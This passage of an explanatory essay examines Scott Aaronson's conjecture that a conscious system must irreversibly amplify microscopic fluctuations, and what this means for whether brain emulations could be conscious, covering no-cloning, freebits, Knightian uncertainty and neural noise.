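# Could a simulated brain be conscious? Digital abstraction and the amplification of microscopic fluctuations

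## Simulated brains and the puzzles they raise

A brain emulation is a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce how a particular brain would respond to any input. Nobody has built one of a human brain, but philosophers and computer scientists have long argued about whether one would be conscious, and many think it plainly would be. In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explored a reason it might not be. Perhaps a conscious system has to keep turning microscopic fluctuations into lasting large-scale records, as an inseparable part of its operation, and a simulation that anyone can copy, predict and replay does not do this.

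### What a brain emulation is

The usual definition comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's (2008) *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that followed an Oxford workshop. They imagine scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a software model and running it on suitable hardware. They distinguish a simulation, which matches the brain's outward results, from an emulation, which also matches the internal causal steps that lead to those results, at some chosen level of detail.

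Suppose the brain's state x(t) changes under inputs I according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its behaviour is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the brain if it produces the same behaviour, within a tolerance, when started from a matching state. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

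The strict definition is hard to meet for real brains because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two nearly identical copies behave quite differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done. This is a sensible engineering standard, but it treats the brain's microscopic fluctuations as interchangeable, an assumption Aaronson hesitates to make.

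The whole project assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is a level of description below which finer detail doesn't matter. Computers have such a level, so a programmer can emulate an old games console by copying what happens to the bits and ignoring the electric currents underneath. Turbulent fluids don't, because nobody can predict their large-scale motion without following the small eddies too. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level for the brain lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells, well above individual molecules.

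Progress since then has come mostly in small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, complete wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses exist only for small organisms such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail measures about one cubic millimetre, and researchers fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Work on mouse and human brains remains at the proof-of-concept stage.

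Claims of full brain emulation need some care. In The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company Eon Systems describes a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, connected to a virtual body. Its published brain model builds on 2024 work by Philip Shiu and colleagues. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains that this earlier model was simple. It gave every neuron the same electrical parameters and took the strength of each connection from the wiring diagram, multiplied by a single constant. Such a model can reproduce some simple behaviours, but it leaves out most of what would make it a copy of one particular fly. Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. But Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, finds it plausible in Asimov Press'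 *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades.

### Consciousness and the right computation

A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that system. A person sitting in a hot bath feels the heat, whereas the thermostat on the boiler responds to heat but presumably feels nothing. Consciousness in this sense is distinct from intelligence and fluent speech, which a system might conceivably have without being conscious.

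The engineers mostly don't address this question. Sandberg and Bostrom list "mind emulation", an emulation that has subjective experiences like those of the original, among their levels of success, but they set it aside as poorly understood and hard to test. Zanichelli and colleagues do not discuss consciousness. Aaronson, in *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 reply to the physicist Roger Penrose, recalls trying to define consciousness in front of an audience that included philosophers. He first proposed that people count a being as conscious if they regard destroying it as murder. When the philosophers picked holes in that definition, he offered a vaguer one, that consciousness is whatever people need such a word for when they deliberate about right and wrong.

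Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whether it runs on neurons or silicon chips. If this is true, an emulation of a brain seems almost certain to be conscious, because by definition it goes through the same internal steps as the brain. The only remaining worry would be whether the engineers had emulated the brain in fine enough detail.

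Aaronson reports how his colleagues in computer science argue for this view. Brains are physical machines, they say, and brains are conscious. If a surgeon replaced your neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job, your behaviour would never change, and they find it hard to believe that your experience would end at, say, the forty-billionth chip. They also argue that, since everyone agrees it would be monstrous to dismiss a person's pleas for mercy because of their skin colour, it should not be acceptable to dismiss such pleas because the brain behind them contains semiconductors.

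These are good arguments, though the surgical one assumes its most important ingredient, a chip that does everything relevant that a neuron does. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks how anyone would establish that a chip was equivalent in this way. Functionalists also owe an account of what counts as carrying out a computation, and a handful of thought experiments make that debt hard to ignore:

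- If a computer runs your simulated brain three times and takes a majority vote, purely as a safeguard against errors, does it create three conscious minds or one?
- Would you exist in a lookup table, larger than the observable universe, that stores your brain's response to every possible sequence of stimuli?
- If everyone on Earth played the part of one neuron by passing slips of paper, and needed years to get through a second of your thoughts, would the crowd bring about your experience?
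- What if a computer ran the simulation entirely on encrypted data, with the only key in another galaxy, so that everyone nearby saw it shuffling gibberish?

In each case the answers are the ones your brain would have given. Only how they are produced has changed, and a functionalist has to decide which changes matter and by what rule. Aaronson thinks anyone who claims to understand consciousness should be able to answer such questions. For seven or eight years he firmly believed that a mind is just a particular computational process, but puzzles like these left him less sure.

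### Some physics

His alternative depends on four ideas from physics.

The macroscopic state of a cup of coffee is what you could measure with ordinary instruments, such as its volume, temperature and colour. Its microscopic state is the exact condition of every molecule in it. An enormous number of microscopic states fit the same macroscopic one, so you can know that the coffee is at 60 degrees without knowing anything about any single molecule. A microscopic fluctuation is a small, uncontrolled difference in the microscopic state, such as one molecule moving slightly faster than it might have. It usually has no visible effect. To amplify a fluctuation is to make something visible depend on it.

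Milk poured into coffee spreads and never separates out again. Yet the laws that govern the molecules work essentially as well backwards as forwards, and a film of two molecules colliding would look normal in reverse. The milk's behaviour is one-way because vastly more microscopic arrangements look like mixed coffee than like coffee with a separate blob of milk. Physicists measure this with entropy, which grows with the number of arrangements that fit a macroscopic state, and they call the resulting direction the arrow of time. A process is irreversible when nobody can run it backwards.

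When Aaronson says that nobody can reverse a process, he means that no future technology could, not only that nobody has the skill. If you burn a letter, the ash, the smoke and the light of the flames still contain the information that was on the page, in scrambled form. Someone with unlimited control over matter could perhaps put the ash and smoke back together, but they could never catch the light already leaving the Earth, because nothing travels faster.

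Decoherence is the quantum version of information leaking into the surroundings. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of distinguishable alternatives such as being here and being there. These alternatives can interfere, meaning that their contributions add up or cancel out as waves do. Interference disappears once information about which alternative is the case has spread into the surroundings. For example, light bouncing off a speck of dust in a sunlit room carries away a record of the speck's position, whether or not anyone is looking. A speck in two places at once would therefore lose any detectable interference almost immediately.

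The last idea is the no-cloning theorem: no physical procedure can copy an unknown quantum state exactly. A photocopier works because it can read a page without changing it, and nobody can read an arbitrary quantum state in that way. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a machine correctly copies the two basic states of a quantum bit, so that |0⟩ becomes |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ becomes |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, which means that the machine must treat a superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ as the sum of its parts, and it will produce

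a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩.

Two genuine copies would instead be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩),

which also contains the terms ab|0⟩|1⟩ and ab|1⟩|0⟩. The two results agree only if a or b is zero, that is, only if there was no superposition to copy. Computer files escape the problem because their bits are always plainly 0 or 1. An engineer can still move an unknown quantum state from one place to another by a procedure called quantum teleportation, but it destroys the original.

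This would rule out copying a brain only if a good enough copy had to be accurate down to the quantum level, and Aaronson treats that as an open question.

### Where the conjecture comes from

The idea that minds might depend on amplified atomic events is older than the computer. Aaronson quotes a letter that Alan Turing wrote in 1932 to the mother of a friend who had died. Turing supposed that the will determines what atoms do in a small part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies the result. He later dropped the mysticism, but in 1951 he still conceded that quantum uncertainty might make real brains impossible to predict.

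Aaronson's 2013 essay, written for the centenary of Turing's birth, is mainly about free will. He asks how well an outsider could ever predict a person's choices without destroying the person's brain. He is interested in unpredictability that goes beyond that of a die or a radioactive atom, for which physicists can agree on the odds. He calls it Knightian, the economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can put into agreed probabilities. He mentions consciousness occasionally, but says he will do his best not to address it directly.

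Aaronson did tackle it the following year, at an IBM workshop on how the classical world emerges from quantum physics. He looked for a position between two extremes. One is the claim that any suitable computation is conscious, wherever and however it happens, with all the puzzles that follow. The other is to reserve consciousness for brains. The philosopher John Searle does this by appealing to the brain's "biological causal powers", but Aaronson thinks this only restates the problem, like explaining a sleeping pill by its power to cause sleep. Penrose at least names a physical mechanism. He thinks structures in neurons called microtubules respond to gravitational effects that no computer could calculate. Aaronson respects the attempt but sees no evidence for the new physics. He also doesn't see how it would help, since a machine that solved uncomputable problems would seem just as robotic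 as one that did not.

Aaronson's own suggestion requires no change to known physics. He suggests that a conscious system, in addition to whatever computation it performs, must continually amplify microscopic fluctuations into irreversible macroscopic records as an intrinsic part of its operation. He offers this only as a necessary condition. He told a commenter that decoherence alone is clearly not enough and that he has no idea what else a conscious system might need.

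Aaronson denies that the brain is a quantum computer in any interesting sense. Delicate quantum states would not last in its warm, wet interior, and the problems quantum computers are good at bear little resemblance to those people are good at. A conscious quantum computer would also be no less mysterious than a conscious ordinary one. He rejects the idea that consciousness causes decoherence, since trillions of decoherence events take place every second in stars and asteroids with nobody there to notice. He does not doubt that a computer could simulate a brain. When a biologist asked how he could be so confident, he answered that he would simulate one atom by atom, given a big enough computer and the relevant initial conditions. But it may be physically impossible to get those conditions for a particular living brain.

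Aaronson introduced the written version of the talk with a joke that it was for entertainment only. He says that he "certainly" does not know the position to be correct, and that he defends it more because he thinks it deserves a hearing than from conviction. He has no argument from first principles that he finds convincing, and relies instead on the number of puzzles that would go away if the conjecture were true. That is a reason to examine the conjecture, but a weak reason to believe it. Aaronson himself warns in an earlier essay that the trouble copyable minds would cause for philosophers is no evidence that minds cannot be copied.

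## The requirement that microscopic fluctuations be amplified

Aaronson's conjecture has three conditions. The system must undergo irreversible decoherence, it must amplify microscopic fluctuations, and the amplification must be intrinsic to its operation, meaning that nobody could cleanly separate it from the system's information processing. These conditions are easy to confuse, and several objections to the conjecture succeed against only one of them.

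### What a warm laptop lacks

Irreversible decoherence happens almost everywhere. Aaronson says the heat you can feel coming off a laptop shows that it produces plenty. If consciousness needed only this and the right computation, a laptop running a brain emulation would already qualify as conscious, and the conjecture would hardly differ from computational functionalism.

But the laptop's calculations depend on the voltages in its transistors, not on the heat, and those voltages stay the same whatever individual molecules are doing. In principle someone could read all the voltages without harming the machine, load them into a second laptop and know how the first would respond to any input.

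Amplification is less common than decoherence, but it is not rare. A Geiger counter turns the decay of a single atom into an audible click, and a computer with a quantum random number generator does something similar. You could easily build a second counter whose clicks have the same statistics as the first's, but not one that clicks at the same instants. Matching the statistics is surely good enough for a Geiger counter.

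These devices have a clean digital abstraction layer, which a conscious system would have to lack. Such a layer is a large-scale description of the system that an outsider could obtain without destroying it. Given knowledge of the system's surroundings, the description predicts its behaviour to excellent accuracy, and it represents any quantum uncertainty as random noise with known statistics. You can then think of the noise as something the system observes, like a coin tossed in front of it, and leave it out of your account of the system itself.

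| System | Irreversible decoherence | Amplifies fluctuations | Amplifying inseparable from processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, perfectly reversible quantum computer | No | No | No |
| Ordinary laptop | Yes | Not in its calculations | No |
| Geiger counter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laptop with a quantum random number generator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Animal brain | Yes | Plausibly | Unknown |

The hypothesis therefore depends mainly on inseparability. A commenter on the talk asked whether it was simply that consciousness belongs to the classical, non-quantum world. Aaronson agreed only in part. On this view, consciousness could arise only where the quantum and classical regimes are coupled, so neither a fully coherent quantum process nor a fully classical one that outsiders could copy and predict would be conscious.

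This requirement does not restrict consciousness to biology. Engineers might one day build computers whose parts are sensitive to microscopic fluctuations in much the way neurons are, so that nobody could model a particular machine well without taking it apart. No factory could make identical copies of such a computer. Each would differ a little, "like fancy artisanal furniture", and Aaronson accepts that it might be conscious.

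He doesn't say how much amplification a system would need. When a commenter asked whether a single photon escaping from a quantum computer could suddenly make it conscious, he answered that one photon carries away too little information to matter. Another commenter preferred to treat the condition as a scale, which he called a very fair reaction. A scale would suit the physics better, since machines can leak and amplify to any degree, but it would mean that some emulations were slightly conscious.

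### Why amplification might prevent copying

Suppose that a system's next action depends on the spins of certain particles inside it. To predict the system, an outsider has to know the quantum state of those particles. They cannot in general determine that state by measurement, and the no-cloning theorem prevents them from making copies to measure, so they have no sure way to build a second system that will behave like the first, perhaps not even on average. This argument requires only that the particles keep their own states until something amplifies them, not that large, delicate quantum states spread across the whole system.

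Aaronson thinks we may need quantum mechanics to rule out copying a brain, even though there are many ordinary reasons why nobody can do it now. Someone can imagine a future technology that overcomes any practical obstacle, such as a swarm of scanning nanorobots. Only an obstacle in the laws of physics would remain, and classical physics has no known principle that stops a predictor from learning a system's state as precisely as it likes.

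There is some evidence that physical objects can hide their workings in this way. Research on quantum copy-protection, to which Aaronson has contributed, aims to create a quantum state that lets its owner run a piece of software but not make more working copies. Such a state is possible in theory, at least in a few special cases. It would interact with the world in a useful way while concealing the information needed to predict what it will do in future. This shows that the idea is coherent, but cryptographers design such states for secrecy, so they are weak evidence about what evolution has produced.

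How accurate a copy has to be also depends on what kind of noise the spins produce. If the noise follows well-defined probabilities, a copy with different spins will be as good as the original, just as one Geiger counter is as good as another. For the difference in spins to matter, the fluctuations have to be unpredictable in a stronger sense than ordinary random noise.

### Uncertainty without agreed odds

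In his essay on free will, Aaronson contrasts our uncertainty about whether the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from today with our uncertainty about whether humans will contact an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years. Almost everyone would put the chance of an even digit at one half, but there is no such agreement about the chance of contact, so only the second uncertainty is Knightian.

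Programmers meet the same distinction. A bug that appears only when a random number generator returns 3456 may be tolerable, because it will rarely occur. A bug that appears only when the user types 3456 is much more serious, because that may be the one number the user cares about. Someone facing Knightian uncertainty might say that a homeowner will default on a mortgage with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and decline to narrow the range. Mathematically, they hold a set of probability distributions, whereas a roulette player holds only one.

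Aaronson insists on this because he thinks ordinary quantum randomness is useless for freedom. Given a large sample of radioactive atoms, physicists can predict almost perfectly what fraction will have decayed by a given time. If a robot used such decays as its source of random numbers, and you replaced the atoms with a program that generated similar numbers, it would be strange to say that you had taken away the robot's free will.

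Some probability theorists reject Knightian uncertainty because they think a rational person's bets always reveal a definite probability. Aaronson answers that this assumes a rational person will accept one side or the other of any bet. He adds that even if everyone did have definite probabilities, two rational people could start from different ones. These replies are fair, but they show only that people can lack agreed odds, not that anything in nature would be unpredictable to every possible predictor. Aaronson also concedes that no current physical theory requires Knightian uncertainty the way quantum mechanics requires probabilistic uncertainty.

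### Freebits

If nature does contain uncertainty of this sort, Aaronson can think of only one possible source, the initial state of the universe. Physical laws describe how a state changes, but no known law determines the state at the Big Bang or gives probabilities for the possible states. Some quantum bits today may have carried this uncertainty since then. He calls them freebits, meaning quantum bits whose most complete physical description still involves Knightian uncertainty. They have to be quantum because a predictor could read an ordinary bit without disturbing it.

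A freebit must have no past macroscopic determinant anywhere in its history. Aaronson uses this term for any large-scale fact that someone could have measured harmlessly, long before an event, to obtain accurate odds for it. If you detect a beam of light whose polarisation drifts in a way you can't explain, the light might contain freebits. Then you discover that it comes from a laser in the next room and that the laser itself is drifting. The laser's condition is a past macroscopic determinant, because someone could have measured its settings without disturbing them and worked out the odds for the light. The light's polarisation therefore doesn't count as a freebit, even if freebits originally caused the drift.

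The best-known candidate is the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, which accounts for a few per cent of the static on an old television set. Many of its photons have apparently travelled undisturbed since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and they interact readily with matter. But the hot gas that emitted them may itself count as a macroscopic determinant. Rock would also shield someone deep in a mine from the radiation, and it would be odd if people lost their freedom by going underground. Aaronson concludes that this radiation can't be the only source of freebits. He thinks that finding out whether freebits exist would take something like a census of all the causal chains from the early universe to us, and he accepts that his picture is false if they don't exist.

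A freebit would also need some way to affect a decision, and Aaronson suggests that chaos could amplify its effect. Chaos alone leaves a system deterministic, and chaos acting on ordinary quantum noise makes it merely random. If chaos acted on freebits, even the probabilities of the system's behaviour would be unpredictable. Whether anything like this happens in neurons is a biological question.

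In the comments on the 2014 talk, Aaronson says that the "microscopic fluctuations" in the amplification requirement ought to be those left over from the very early universe, because a predictor could in principle trace any others to their source and learn their probabilities. This makes the requirement much harder to meet than the talk suggests. The talk doesn't mention freebits when it states the requirement, so it's natural to assume that ordinary thermal or quantum noise could satisfy it. You could relax the requirement by considering only a predictor who starts today and has to work from a scan. But then whether a system met the requirement would depend on whether somebody had kept good enough records of its past, and its consciousness seems unlikely to depend on that.

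### Weather, lava lamps and a gerbil

Chaos also amplifies small disturbances in the atmosphere and in the wax of a lava lamp, which nobody thinks are conscious. Amplification could still be necessary for consciousness, since a lava lamp also does nothing resembling what a brain computes. But Aaronson wants criteria strict enough that the weather doesn't count as Knightian at all, because forecasters can arguably attach reliable probabilities to it. When they announce a 70 per cent chance of rain, it should rain on about 70 per cent of those days. You could presumably film a lava lamp for a month and produce similar forecasts for the wax.

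This defence could weaken the conjecture. Forecasters predict the weather without knowing the state of every molecule in the sky, and a good enough model of a person might work without including the state of every molecule in the head. One commenter on the talk pointed out that people are already fairly predictable, and that he could ride a bus confident that the other passengers wouldn't start a knife fight or suddenly start dancing. Predicting everything someone will say is much harder than that, but chaos alone doesn't determine how much of a person's behaviour can be predicted.

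Aaronson's gerbil objection presents a harder case. A deterministic AI program, whose code is open to inspection, is connected to a box with a gerbil inside. Whenever the program has to choose between equally good options, it checks which way the gerbil is running. If gerbils amplify freebits, so that nobody can give even the odds of what the animal will do, then the AI and the gerbil together are unpredictable in exactly the way the conjecture requires. Yet it's hard to believe that adding the gerbil has made the AI free, or conscious. If it hasn't, it isn't clear why amplified molecular fluctuations should make a brain free or conscious.

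The answer has to be that the computer is separable from the gerbil, which is the source of the unpredictability. An engineer can draw a line between them, copy everything on the computer's side, and run the copy with another gerbil or with a recording of the first one. On the definition in the talk, the computer has a clean digital abstraction layer and the gerbil is part of its surroundings. According to the conjecture, an engineer could not draw such a line in a brain.

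This handles the case as I have described it only because the gerbil sits in a box. Imagine engineers shrink the gerbil and add more of them, until every simulated neuron has its own unpredictable source and draws on it thousands of times a second. The code can still be copied perfectly, so the system is still separable by the definition, no matter how pervasive the noise is. But then a neuroscientist could try to describe a brain in the same way, treating the cells and synapses as the machinery and the jostling of molecules as a stream of inputs. The attempt would fail only if nobody could read the machinery itself without destroying it.

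"Cleanly separable" therefore comes down to whether an outsider can copy the part that does the processing. That is a legitimate physical question, and the answer can sort systems into copyable and uncopyable ones. It doesn't explain why noise that can't be separated from the machinery should matter to experience when the same noise arriving through a wire does not. The commenter on the bus made a related objection. Good engineers protect a system from stray photons and small glitches, so under the conjecture nothing well built would be conscious, and consciousness would depend on something close to shoddy design. He admitted that this was a matter of taste, but nothing in the conjecture gives us a reason to think he is wrong.

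### The argument from solved puzzles

Aaronson mentions a possible argument from the experience of time passing, which seems central to consciousness and may be linked to the growth of entropy. He doesn't pursue this argument, and instead defends the requirement by pointing to the puzzles it would remove.

Suppose someone proposes to email a description of your brain to Mars, build a copy there and painlessly kill the original. If the conjecture is right, you have a clear reason to refuse, because the copy's microscopic state would have no direct causal link to yours. Quantum teleportation could send your exact state, and it would destroy the original in the process, so there would be no original left to kill. The conjecture also implies that lookup tables and crowds passing slips of paper would not be conscious, unless someone built them in a strange way that left them without a clean abstraction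 layer.

Copying also makes it unclear how to assign probabilities. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and starts one copy of a simulated person if it lands tails, or 100 copies if it lands heads. You wake up as one of the copies. If you think you are equally likely to be any of the copies that might exist, the odds favour heads by 100 to 1, so the probability of heads is 100/101. If you think the existence of other copies tells you nothing about a fair coin, the probability is 1/2. If heads produced infinitely many copies, the first method would make you certain of heads without checking the coin. This problem arises only if simulated people are conscious, because otherwise nobody could wake up as a copy.

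Many cosmologists expect the distant future universe to be almost empty and to last for ever. Quantum mechanics gives a tiny but non-zero probability that random fluctuations in that emptiness will assemble a brain exactly like yours, complete with false memories, which has one thought and then freezes to death. This is called a Boltzmann brain. Over infinite time there would be infinitely many of them, so it seems to follow that you are almost certainly one. Physicists disagree about whether a theory that makes this prediction should be rejected.

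Aaronson says that if consciousness requires full participation in the arrow of time, Boltzmann brains aren't conscious and the problem they pose goes away. He notes that the physicists Kim Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that the late universe will settle into a state in which nothing changes. A measurement of that state might find a brain, but nobody will be there to measure it, so there is no reason to say that any brain ever appears.

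A commenter asked why a larger fluctuation couldn't last long enough to do some amplifying itself. Aaronson replied with the Boddy, Carroll and Pollack argument and a second argument based on the early universe. A Boltzmann brain appears long after everything has settled into equilibrium, so it has no causal connection to the early state of the universe and cannot contain freebits. His reply is consistent, but it shows that the requirement as stated in the talk cannot exclude larger fluctuations without either a separate argument from physics or the much more speculative idea of freebits.

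Aaronson also tries to show that functionalism leads toward increasingly extreme positions. Functionalists say that an accurate enough simulation of a conscious person would be conscious. He asks whether it would still be conscious if someone encrypted it, stored it as a table, or never consulted the table. The physicist Max Tegmark goes furthest, asking why a simulation needs to exist physically at all when it already exists as mathematics. A complete description of your life presumably occurs somewhere in the digits of π. Nobody has proved that π contains every sequence of digits, but other numbers that do are easy to write down, so the argument doesn't depend on π. Most scientifically minded people object at this point that a program has to run on something. Aaronson replies that once physical existence is a condition of consciousness, taking part in the arrow of time might as well be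 another.

It's a neat move, but you can require a program to run, as a process in time with causes and effects, without requiring it to amplify anything. An ordinary laptop meets that weaker condition. Some people also accept the conclusion at the bottom of the slope. In an online discussion of the talk, *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, one participant saw no need to treat physics as separate from mathematics, and proposed to deal with both Boltzmann brains and the digits of π by giving more weight to observers who are simpler to specify. He argued that it takes far less information to pick out your brain using the laws of physics than to locate one freak fluctuation in an endless void. Whether or not he is right, the conjecture is not the only proposed solution to the puzzles it addresses.

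Another commenter objected to the method itself, saying that if a puzzle arises in two situations, it's suspicious to declare only one of them impossible. The coin puzzle, he said, would also arise for biological brains in vats if they were so similar that you couldn't tell which one you were. Aaronson agreed that puzzles of this kind would remain, but thought that copyable minds make them vastly worse. In most cases, he argued, you can refuse to think of yourself as a random member of some large group, but this is much harder when the other members have experiences identical to your own.

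The list of puzzles gives the conjecture less support than its length suggests. Most of the puzzles begin with someone copying, rerunning or reversing a mind, so any rule that denied consciousness to copyable systems would remove them all. They should count as closer to one puzzle than to ten. A rule that only carbon-based creatures are conscious would remove most of the same cases. Aaronson has a good answer to that rule. He argues that a dividing line must rest on objective facts that anyone could check and that plausibly matter morally, and must not be the sort of line that people could use to dismiss intelligent aliens or a disliked minority. The conjecture meets this standard better than the carbon rule does.

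Successfully copying a brain would refute the amplification requirement, but finding that brains can't be copied would do little to confirm it. A functionalist could accept that finding and still believe that emulations are conscious.

### Whether anything is truly irreversible

Some commenters doubted that the conjecture had any content. One asked whether any macroscopic object doesn't take part in the arrow of time, since even moving a stapler leaves traces that nobody can fully remove. Aaronson answered with the inseparability condition, which isn't trivially true of everything because existing digital computers clearly fail it. But he admitted that it is far from obvious whether any object passes. It will always be much easier to prove that an object fails, by finding a clean abstraction layer, than to prove that it passes, by showing that no such layer exists.

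A deeper worry is that the basic laws of physics are reversible, so decoherence looks permanent only because nobody can control all the particles that carry the information away. Aaronson accepts this. During the talk, a questioner asked him to imagine the solar system sealed inside the boundary of an anti-de Sitter space (a universe with a negative cosmological constant), which in effect reflects everything back. Given enough time, all the escaped information would return and the separated quantum alternatives would interfere again. Nothing inside would be irreversible, so by his standard nobody inside could be conscious.

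He replies that we don't seem to live in such a universe. Our universe's expansion is accelerating, so it is approaching de Sitter space, in which a horizon surrounds every observer and light that crosses it never comes back. An action can then be irreversible in the sense that the records of it are heading for that horizon, where nobody will ever collect them.

If cosmologists discovered that the cosmological constant was negative, Aaronson would conclude that his proposal had failed, not that nobody had ever been conscious. That is sensible, but it means that a measurement in astronomy could refute a theory of the mind. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested in the comments that it would be more prudent to study how quantum systems lose information to their surroundings without relying on speculative cosmology.

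Another commenter proposed a sharper test. Suppose a quantum computer that thinks deep thoughts lets enough photons escape to satisfy the conjecture, and a mirror sits at the end of their path. In one position, the mirror returns the photons to the computer and everything remains reversible, while in the other, the photons fly off into space forever. A radioactive atom determines the mirror's position, with equal probability for each. The commenter asked whether the computer would then be conscious half the time.

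Aaronson answered that the machine is never conscious, because someone has set it up so that its operation could have been reversed, whether or not anyone reverses it. Similarly, he takes the fact that an AI could be copied as evidence that it was never conscious. He doesn't think that making the copy switches its consciousness off.

This improves on the talk, where he accepted that one might have to look billions of years ahead to learn whether a being's decoherence was really irreversible. Consciousness no longer depends on how a later coin toss turns out, but it now depends on what the laws of physics would allow somebody to build. If advanced aliens could surround the Earth with mirrors good enough to return every photon, the conjecture would be wrong about us. He expects that any real mirror would fall apart or leak long before that, and invited readers to check the calculation. He may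 well be right, but it seems strange for a theory of consciousness to depend on how durable mirrors are.

Luke Somers, another commenter, proposed a version that avoids all this. He imagined a simulated person called Alice who runs on a quantum computer and dumps her waste entropy into a simulated room. Later, a random event determines whether the room's entropy escapes into space or the whole computation runs backwards to its starting point. The physical events before that moment are the same in both cases, so he thought it made no sense to call Alice conscious in only one of them. On his account, her consciousness depends on getting rid of entropy locally while she is thinking. If the room fills up, she can no longer do this, and her consciousness ends.

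This is more plausible as physics, but a warm laptop also gets rid of entropy locally, so it would qualify as conscious. Somers accepted that result and thought a crowd passing letters would be conscious too. To avoid it, a defender of the conjecture would have to rely only on inseparability and uncopyability. That might be an advantage, because the no-cloning theorem holds in any universe that obeys quantum mechanics, whatever the sign of its cosmological constant. The reduced conjecture would therefore not depend on astronomical observations.

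### Conscious to whom?

After the talk, several people told Aaronson that they would agree with him if he made the view relative to the observer. On this version, if aliens were running our whole universe as a simulation and could copy, predict and rewind us at will, they shouldn't regard us as conscious, but we should still regard one another as conscious. The only facts about who is conscious would be facts about who should regard whom as conscious.

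Aaronson accepted this and said it made little difference to him. He argued that we can ignore the aliens if they never contact us, since their existence then has no consequences for us. But if they do contact us and demonstrate their powers, he thought we ought to agree with them that we are automata. A commenter asked whether he would then accept that nobody need have any moral concern for him, and he said yes.

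The relative version fits part of the theory well, because predictability depends on who is predicting. Aaronson has to remove that dependence in his essay by stipulating the best predictor that physics allows. But the relative version fits badly with the "something it is like" sense of consciousness, which he adopts elsewhere in the comments. A person with a toothache feels pain whether or not anyone has scanned them. The commenter who had asked about moral concern raised this difficulty when he said he could not imagine any reasoning that would lead him to conclude that he was not conscious.

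Aaronson suggests in another comment that questions about which entities are conscious may really be questions about how we ought to treat them. That would make sense of the relative version when it is applied to other people. It makes less sense of one's own case, where his answers conflict. When he discusses brain science, he says that finding a clean abstraction layer in the brain would prove his view wrong and vindicate the functionalists, but when he discusses the aliens, he says the same finding would prove that we are automata. The first answer is better, because people have much stronger grounds for believing that they are conscious than for believing anything about freebits.

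## Whether brains have a clean abstraction layer

Aaronson's conjecture depends on whether anyone could copy and predict a brain without destroying it, which is a question for experiments. He says a brain has a clean digital abstraction layer only if some of its large-scale features hold everything relevant to memory and thought, and behave like an ordinary digital computation with random noise added. The most likely candidates are the wiring between neurons, the strength of each synapse (the junction where one neuron passes signals to another) and the timing of spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send).

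### From a photon to a decision

Aaronson asks us to imagine someone who knows the quantum state of the entire universe and wants to change one person's decision, without changing anything else except what follows from that decision. Could they do it by altering a single photon that strikes the person's brain? The chain of events would go roughly like this:

1. An electron absorbs the photon. This slightly alters the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, a protein pore in the membrane of a neuron.
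2. The channel opens when it would otherwise have stayed shut. Sodium flows in and raises the neuron's voltage a little, which makes nearby channels more likely to open too. If the neuron was already on the verge of firing, the process feeds on itself and the neuron produces a spike.
3. The spike reaches the neuron's synapses. Some of them release a chemical signal, and a few of the receiving neurons fire when they would otherwise have stayed silent.
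4. The pattern of firing across the brain drifts away from the course it would have taken. The person had been hesitating over a job in a new city, and now accepts it.

Chance enters this chain at several points. Sodium channels open and close irregularly, and neuroscientists usually model this as a random process. Synapses are also unreliable. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* (Bernardi, Doron and colleagues, 2021) simulates the part of a rat's brain that handles touch from the whiskers. In the simulation, one type of connection fails about half the time when the sending neuron is firing slowly, in line with laboratory measurements.

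Aaronson's picture depends on how long the amplification takes, so he disagrees with people who find the photon story so plausible that they see nothing left to investigate. He suggests that a delay of ten seconds between the quantum event and the neural firing it influences would presumably be fine, but that a delay of a year would make any connection between them absurd.

The delay depends on how quickly small differences grow. In a chaotic system, a difference that starts at size d₀ grows on average like d₀e^(λt), where λ is a number called the Lyapunov exponent. It therefore reaches size D after a time

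t = ln(D/d₀)/λ.

The starting size of a disturbance has little effect on how long it takes to grow, because that time depends on the logarithm of the size. Suppose, for illustration, that differences grow by a factor of e every 50 milliseconds. A disturbance a million times smaller would then need only about 0.7 seconds longer to have the same effect. But this holds only if the disturbance survives. A channel that opens in a neuron far from its firing threshold may change nothing outside that neuron.

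Aaronson also asks whether the photon leaves other traces. If it affected many other large-scale features of the world, separately from its effect on the brain, a predictor could measure those features without touching the brain. Aaronson therefore requires the photon's influence to be "surgical", with almost all its visible consequences passing through the person's neural activity. The experiments below bear on speed but not on these side effects. A trace would also help a predictor only if it appeared before the decision and could be distinguished from the traces of many other molecular events.

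### What a single spike can do

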